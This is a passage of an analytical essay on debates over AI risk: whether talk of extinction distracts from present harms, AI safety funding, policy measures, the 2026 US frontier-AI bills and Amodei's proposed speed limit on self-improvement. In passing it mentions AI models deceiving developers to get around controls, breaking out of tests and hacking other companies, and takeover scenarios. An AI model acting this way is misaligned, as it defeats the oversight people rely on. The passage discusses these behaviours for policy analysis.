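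The second premise is that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, and organizations that work on it still receive funding. They accept that there may be some tradeoffs, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

Their reply shows that the critics haven't proved their case, but steady funding for AI ethics doesn't show that the critics are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research on AI's dangers grows like this:

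Before: $100 million in total, 80% for present harms = $80 million

After: $300 million in total, 50% for present harms = $150 million

The share of funding for work on present harms has fallen, but the amount has nearly doubled. Whether the talk of extinction distracted anyone depends on how much that work would have received without it, which nobody can look up. The talk helped if the figure would have been $120 million, but cost that work $50 million if it would have been $200 million.

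Even if the Distraction Argument is sound, it says nothing about how large the existential risk is.

### Do extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms?

The claim that warnings of extinction distract the public is easier to test than the rest of the argument. If it is true, people who read such warnings should worry less about bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

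Three of the four groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

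The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, about 3.5 of them (69 × 5%) would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

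| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they slightly increased it. Whatever they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

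The main result in favor of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, a little under 5% of the range of the 1-to-10 scale. It just missed statistical significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051), and the larger June study did not replicate it. This is good evidence against a large and reliable effect, but a small one remains possible. The claim in the paper's title that these narratives "do not distract" is therefore stronger than the results support. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false.

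The study also can't show how money or legislators' time gets divided. Participants could rate both kinds of danger 9 out of 10, but a foundation has to split its money between them, and a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't use that time for a hearing on housing discrimination. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

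### Who feels excluded from AI safety?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) focus on researchers rather than the public. They argue that equating AI safety with preventing extinction may shut out researchers who want AI to be safe for other reasons, and could make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. Neither author dismisses existential risk, and Kasirzadeh wrote the paper on accumulative risk.

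To find out what safety researchers study, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened the resulting 2,783 papers, kept 383, and sorted those into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, in which a system performs badly because its data contain errors or unusual cases. Other papers dealt with attacks designed to fool AI systems, or with agents that might do something dangerous while learning by trial and error. The least common type included papers on agents that tamper with their own rewards and papers that discuss existential risk directly.

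The choice of papers explains part of this result. A search for words such as "robust" finds papers by engineers who work on noisy data and may not think of themselves as AI safety researchers. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where a lot of writing on existential risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review is still good evidence that AI safety includes far more than work on extinction, but it can't show how large each part of the field is.

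It also doesn't test their claim about exclusion, because they counted papers and did not ask researchers whether anything had kept them out. The variety they found could count against the claim, since many people evidently published safety research unrelated to extinction. But those people might still have had little say in setting the field's priorities.

No study seems to have shown that labels such as "doomer" and "denier" have changed what anyone researches. A young researcher might avoid a topic that would put them in the wrong camp, or a reviewer might reject a proposal because of who wrote it, but how often either happens is unknown. Researchers could test for an effect on funding directly by sending funders the same proposal with two different introductions, one about extinction and one about accidents, and comparing their decisions. No experiment of this kind seems to have been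 published.

### Where does the money go?

Funding records are incomplete, but they show that a few donors matter a great deal. The 13 funders in Manifund's main list expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. More than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy:

$1 billion / $1.85 billion ≈ 54%

Manifund warns that many of its figures are guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. It doesn't break down the total by premise. The closest available figure is for 2024, when Open Philanthropy granted $28 million for technical AI safety and 68% of that, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks (Longterm Wiki, 2026, citing a LessWrong analysis). People who doubt the timelines premise tend to ask for this kind of work, although some evaluations test for dangerous behavior instead.

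Skeptics do receive some of this money. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* describes a grant of $863,143 for a project led by Narayanan to measure how well AI can do AI research. The money came from the funder's program on risks from advanced AI, so an organization worried about catastrophe paid a prominent critic of that worry to collect evidence on it. Schmidt Sciences, another funder on Manifund's list, supported Kasirzadeh's work on the review. These examples don't show what share of the money skeptics get, and the public records don't sort grants by what the recipients believe.

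Critics of corporate power have a separate source of funding. Humanity AI has promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI's aim as loosening AI developers' control over the technology. The first grants included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*.

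Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. That isn't the ratio of all spending on present harms to all spending on existential risk, because Humanity AI also covers the arts and education, and universities and civil rights groups do a lot of work on discrimination and privacy that neither figure includes. It is also unclear whether the two funders compete, since a foundation that supports the arts and democracy might never have paid for alignment research.

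The division between them isn't complete either. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which has €50 million to spend over three to seven years, supports work on the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on people, as well as on loss of control. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new safety organizations, is narrower and automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. That rule concerns a proposal's subject, not the applicant's beliefs, so a skeptic with a plan to protect power grids from AI attacks could apply, but someone who wanted to study biased hiring software could not.

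### The case for a shared sense of urgency

A funder has good reasons to be narrow. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than anything else. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement for its AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but that very few people can find and check the projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Time that grantmakers spend debating whether the field's premises are true delays funding for good projects.

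A shared belief that the problem is urgent also helps people act quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its reasons for the increase include shorter AI timelines and the need to prepare for new donors. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If donors had waited for everyone to agree on Carlsmith's six premises, few independent researchers might have been ready to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

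However, the point about limited attention also supports the Distraction Argument. If an hour a grantmaker spends on one proposal is an hour lost to another, then attention is zero-sum inside a funder's office, even if worrying about extinction doesn't stop the public from worrying about jobs. Reviewers who have to decide quickly may also be more tempted to judge unfamiliar applicants by their camp.

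Urgent warnings about extinction have also persuaded donors more than the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so public opinion may have changed since. But if they are right, a movement that wants broad support needs the people who work on present harms.

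A funder can act urgently without requiring everyone to accept the same forecast. At Coefficient Giving, one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams work on subjects that could matter on a range of timelines. The organization's head of AI safety grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive.

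## What does the two-camp picture do to policy?

If legislators think only "doomers" want AI safety rules, those who doubt that AI will kill everyone may vote against rules they have good reason to support. For example, the case for making companies report hacking by their own AI systems doesn't depend on whether AI will cause extinction. People can also wrongly assume that anyone who fears a catastrophe wants to stop AI development, when Dario Amodei, for instance, fears one but opposes a pause.

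David Karpf, who thinks AI insiders are sincere but sees no reason to believe their predictions, fits neither expectation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he wants regulation to change what companies gain from racing. He objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself.

### Which premises does each measure need?

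The table below takes five measures and asks what has to be true for each to be a good idea.

| Measure | What its case needs | Partial skeptics who can support it | Who still has a reason to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | AI systems sometimes do dangerous things, and developers don't always disclose them | Nearly all, including those who blame careless companies | People who think existing law is enough |
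| Outside testing | Developers miss or hide faults that outsiders could find | Those who doubt a takeover but expect accidents or misuse | People who think tests give false comfort |
| Resilience spending | Large failures or attacks are plausible, and people can recover from them | Those who doubt permanent disempowerment | People who expect a superintelligence to defeat any defense |
| Pre-release approval | A released model could do harm that is hard to undo, and officials could recognize it in advance | Those who fear misuse, even if they think alignment is easy | People who expect large companies to influence the officials |
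| A pause | Dangerous systems are near, developers can't make them safe in time, people couldn't correct the failures later, and rival developers would stop too | Few, unless they want a pause for another reason, such as protecting jobs | Anyone who doubts one of these claims |

The case for incident reporting doesn't depend on any of Carlsmith's six premises, but a reporting law has to define an incident, and disagreement about the premises can affect that definition. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft. The draft would count some events that harmed nobody, which the state laws would not, but it omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. People who blame careless companies might accept that omission. But people who expect AI systems to seek power would lose the warning they most want, and skeptics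 who ask for evidence of power-seeking would lose some of it.

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report are natural supporters of resilience spending. Their odds for his premises imply about a 10.4% chance of trillion-dollar failures by 2070 and a 0.21% chance of an existential catastrophe. Comparing the two chances shows how differently they and Carlsmith might rank the measures:

Superforecasters: 10.4% / 0.21% ≈ 50

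Carlsmith: 13.5% / 5.1% ≈ 2.6

The superforecasters consider failures on that scale 50 times as likely as the permanent loss that would follow if nobody could correct them, so they can reasonably give hospitals' backup systems much higher priority than a pause. Planning only for recovery makes less sense with Carlsmith's odds, which imply a more than one-in-three chance that such failures, if they occur, end in catastrophe. Because a pause might also prevent the failures themselves, the probability of permanent loss understates its value in both cases.

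Pre-release approval makes more sense for models that people can download, which the developer can't recall, than for models that run on the developer's own computers, which it can withdraw. Approval also requires officials who can do the work. In its review of a proposed framework for governing frontier models (the most advanced ones), the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that approval would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Because there are only about five frontier developers, it suggested that the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry.

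### Common ground between two opposed forecasts

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists points on which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with three writers of the "AI 2027" scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The two groups disagree about most of the long-term future. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also reviewed Carlsmith's report and given some of the higher estimates of the risk. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft of *Common Ground*. At a two-day workshop that July, he and others had looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

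Their agreement depends on the definition of strong AGI, which is AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. All five expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and they agree that its arrival within a decade would be far from normal. They disagree about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

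The two sides nevertheless back many of the same policies:

- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during and after training.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers.
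- Governments should watch for rapid self-improvement that a company keeps secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with "AI 2027" that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think controls other than alignment can manage such systems. "AI 2027" agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as essential.

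The list covers the first two rows of the table and gives some support to the third, since both sides think AI can help defenders. It doesn't include pre-release approval or a pause. Five people willing to write an essay together may also be easier to reconcile than their followers. They jointly forecast that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 already make that doubtful. Faster progress could therefore reduce their agreement about the near future. The policies may last longer, because the group chose ones it thought sensible however AI develops.

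Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from what people want to keep instead of what they predict in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which the research organization RAND published in March. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both a way for people and AI to coexist that leaves people with meaningful agency, and a global security system that keeps competing powers stable enough to build that coexistence. They say each depends on the other, and hope these prerequisites will turn a polarized debate into work on concrete strategies.

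People who fear a gradual loss of influence and people who fear an AI takeover could both accept the first goal. But agreeing on a goal doesn't settle which measures to take. One person could argue that stability requires the United States to stay ahead of China, and another that it requires both countries to stop. To decide between these positions, policymakers would still have to ask how close dangerous AI is and whether a rival would keep its promises.

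### Resilience or restricted access?

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy of resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb shocks and adapt to them. They argue that AI's social effects are too unpredictable for governments to rely on forecasts or try to prevent every harm. Because they think the risks arise when people deploy AI, they see many points at which hospitals, banks and regulators could limit the damage.

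Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. For AI, it could mean licensing developers or banning downloadable models. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose main dangers include inequality. Restrictions could leave a few companies with most of the power, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect a large share of the world's users. Restrictions also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Defenses outside the model avoid these problems. A model has no way to determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write will be used to sell something or steal a password, but an email filter can block the scam whoever wrote it.

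People who expect sudden gains in capability reply that defenses may not be ready. An invented example makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software, and anyone can download a model that finds the vulnerabilities three months after a company first builds it:

Without restrictions: 12 − 3 = 9 months of exposure

With a nine-month delay before public release: 12 − (3 + 9) = 0 months

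The delay helps only if hospitals start work before the model is public. Otherwise they are exposed for a full year, just as they would be without the delay. They may also need the restricted model to find their own vulnerabilities, so keeping it from them could lengthen the work. Restricting public access while giving defenders early access might work better than either policy alone.

If AI improves gradually, weaker models will expose the worst vulnerabilities years earlier, and the restriction will add little. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong under that assumption, but weaker if one generation of models can do what the previous one couldn't attempt. Resilience also requires that people can still repair things, and "AI 2027" disputes that they could with strong AGI.

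### The bills of 2026

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each included a regulator in the Commerce Department, a testing program and some power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
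| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules on release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Binding standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Power to limit the pace of AI progress | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how quickly capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

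These proposals partly fit the table. Measures that rest on few contested premises should win support most easily, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, backers with very different concerns asked for binding safety standards, independent testing and no federal override of strong state laws. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, signed it alongside Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter described the risks to humanity as "plausibly existential", which is much easier to agree on than a high p(doom).

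The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also argued mostly from widely shared premises. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs mentioned models that break out of tests and hack other companies, and Maloy said developers should show that they had done their homework before powerful systems go into wide use. Neither argument assumes that AI will take over. Schiff came closer to that argument in September, when he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had heard about an existential threat for years. But he also pointed to Congress's failure to regulate social media, which would be a reason to act even if no such threat existed.

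Other facts fit the table less well. The SAFE AI Act draft contains the most contested power, the limit on the pace of AI progress, yet it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. One sponsor isn't a coalition, but her support shows that party membership is a poor guide to which measures someone will accept. Pre-release approval also depends on more premises than reporting does, but Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Officials who worry about cyberattacks can want the power to approve releases without believing in rogue AI.

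Some of the disagreement is about who should regulate AI rather than how dangerous it is. The original FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). FAI, a technology policy group, explains that the bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Whatever his reasons, people who gave all six of Carlsmith's premises the same odds would still disagree about whether Washington or California should write the rules.

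None of the three proposals had become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but any unfinished bill will have to be reintroduced, and President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

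### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei first called for slower progress in September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with capabilities. On November 30 he proposed principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. He accepts much of the argument for catastrophe but rejects two claims that the case for a pause needs.

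Amodei's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter about AI and technology investment, describes the details in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). The government could block a training run or a release when a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power because it rewards safer models. The evaluators would work like bank examiners, who check a bank's practices from the inside.

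The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. During the wait, researchers could carry on with the older model. If the new model would speed up research by some factor, the longest delay from a 60-day wait is:

Delay = 60 × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

If research would be 1.1 times as fast: 60 × (1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 5 days

If research would be 3 times as fast: 60 × (1 − 1/3) = 40 days

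A skeptic can accept this rule more easily than a pause, because it will barely slow anyone down if new models contribute little to research, as Newport might expect. It will have a large effect only if they contribute a lot, which is what worries Amodei.

It may still be too small. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although the company says it may lengthen it. It has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver needs to stop, since slowing down a little won't avert the danger. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement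 took off. The greatest total delay would then be:

At 14 days: 6 × 14 = 84 days

At 60 to 90 days: 6 × 60 = 360 days, to 6 × 90 = 540 days

Even 540 days will seem inadequate to someone who thinks alignment needs decades of research, but could seem very useful to someone who thinks engineers mainly need time to install known safeguards. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during its recent delay.

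### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while small companies that customize models can't. The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound. If complying with a rule cost every developer $5 million a year:

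Company with revenue of $50 million: $5 million / $50 million = 10%

Company with revenue of $50 billion: $5 million / $50 billion = 0.01%

A law can exempt small companies, though. The Great American AI Act draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to FPF. Companies just above such a limit would still have a fair complaint. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, since people can download them and remove their safeguards.

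Anthropic's behavior somewhat supports the suspicion that it wants rules that suit it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. But the draft suggests that Anthropic wanted rules that were too light, whereas Sacks accuses it of wanting rules that are too heavy. Amodei's November principles go well beyond the leaked draft, and whether Anthropic lobbies for a bill that contains them will be a test of his sincerity.

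Fear of capture can also lead to opposite policies. Sacks uses it to argue against the rules. Karpf and Timnit Gebru also think the companies have too much influence, but they want people outside the industry to write and enforce the rules. The charge of capture is therefore a good reason to look closely at who would choose and pay the evaluators, though it doesn't show whether the models are dangerous.

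### How much evidence should come first?

Sacks's critics and supporters also disagree about how strong the evidence of danger should be before a government acts. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They propose beginning with rules that produce evidence and list 15 goals for such rules, including independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

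In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call for a high standard of evidence for the most far-reaching policies, because a law written without understanding a risk could do more harm than good. They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and would prevent all the harm from some danger. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case a year without the rule would cost $30 billion. Research will settle the question within the year:

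Act now: $10 billion

Wait a year: 20% × $30 billion = $6 billion

Waiting is cheaper in this example, but if the harm would be $100 billion, waiting would cost an expected $20 billion and the government should act now. The calculation assumes that the evidence will arrive even if the government doesn't act. If companies hold most of the evidence and don't have to share it, the government could wait a year and learn nothing new.

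The two papers are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency from developers, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy. All of them can support rules meant to reveal what is happening. They disagree mainly about burdensome measures that governments might need before the evidence is clear. Requiring strong evidence for those measures is reasonable, provided that the people who ask for it say what would be enough.

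### The limits of compromise

Some measures do more good than harm only if a contested premise is true. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, only a halt to development would help, because reporting and audits would reveal the approaching danger without stopping it. But a long halt would delay useful products and concentrate power for little benefit if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A pause half as long could satisfy neither side, because it could be too short to solve alignment but long enough to damage the economy.

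One way to make progress is to agree in advance on what would trigger a stricter measure. Bommasani and colleagues suggest matching possible findings to policy responses before anyone knows the results. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, and Kokotajlo expects it to speed up progress dramatically. They could all support a law that would limit AI-driven research only if independent evaluators found that AI was doing most of the research. Each side would expect a different outcome, but neither would have to give up its forecast first.

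A trigger is useful only if someone is watching for it and has the legal power to act. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If all developers were improving their models at twice the earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they would make about three years' worth of progress at the old pace in those 18 months. Waiting for the two sides to agree is also a policy, because it lets developers set their own limits until a law takes effect. Anthropic, for example, has a 14-day limit on using a new model to build the next one.
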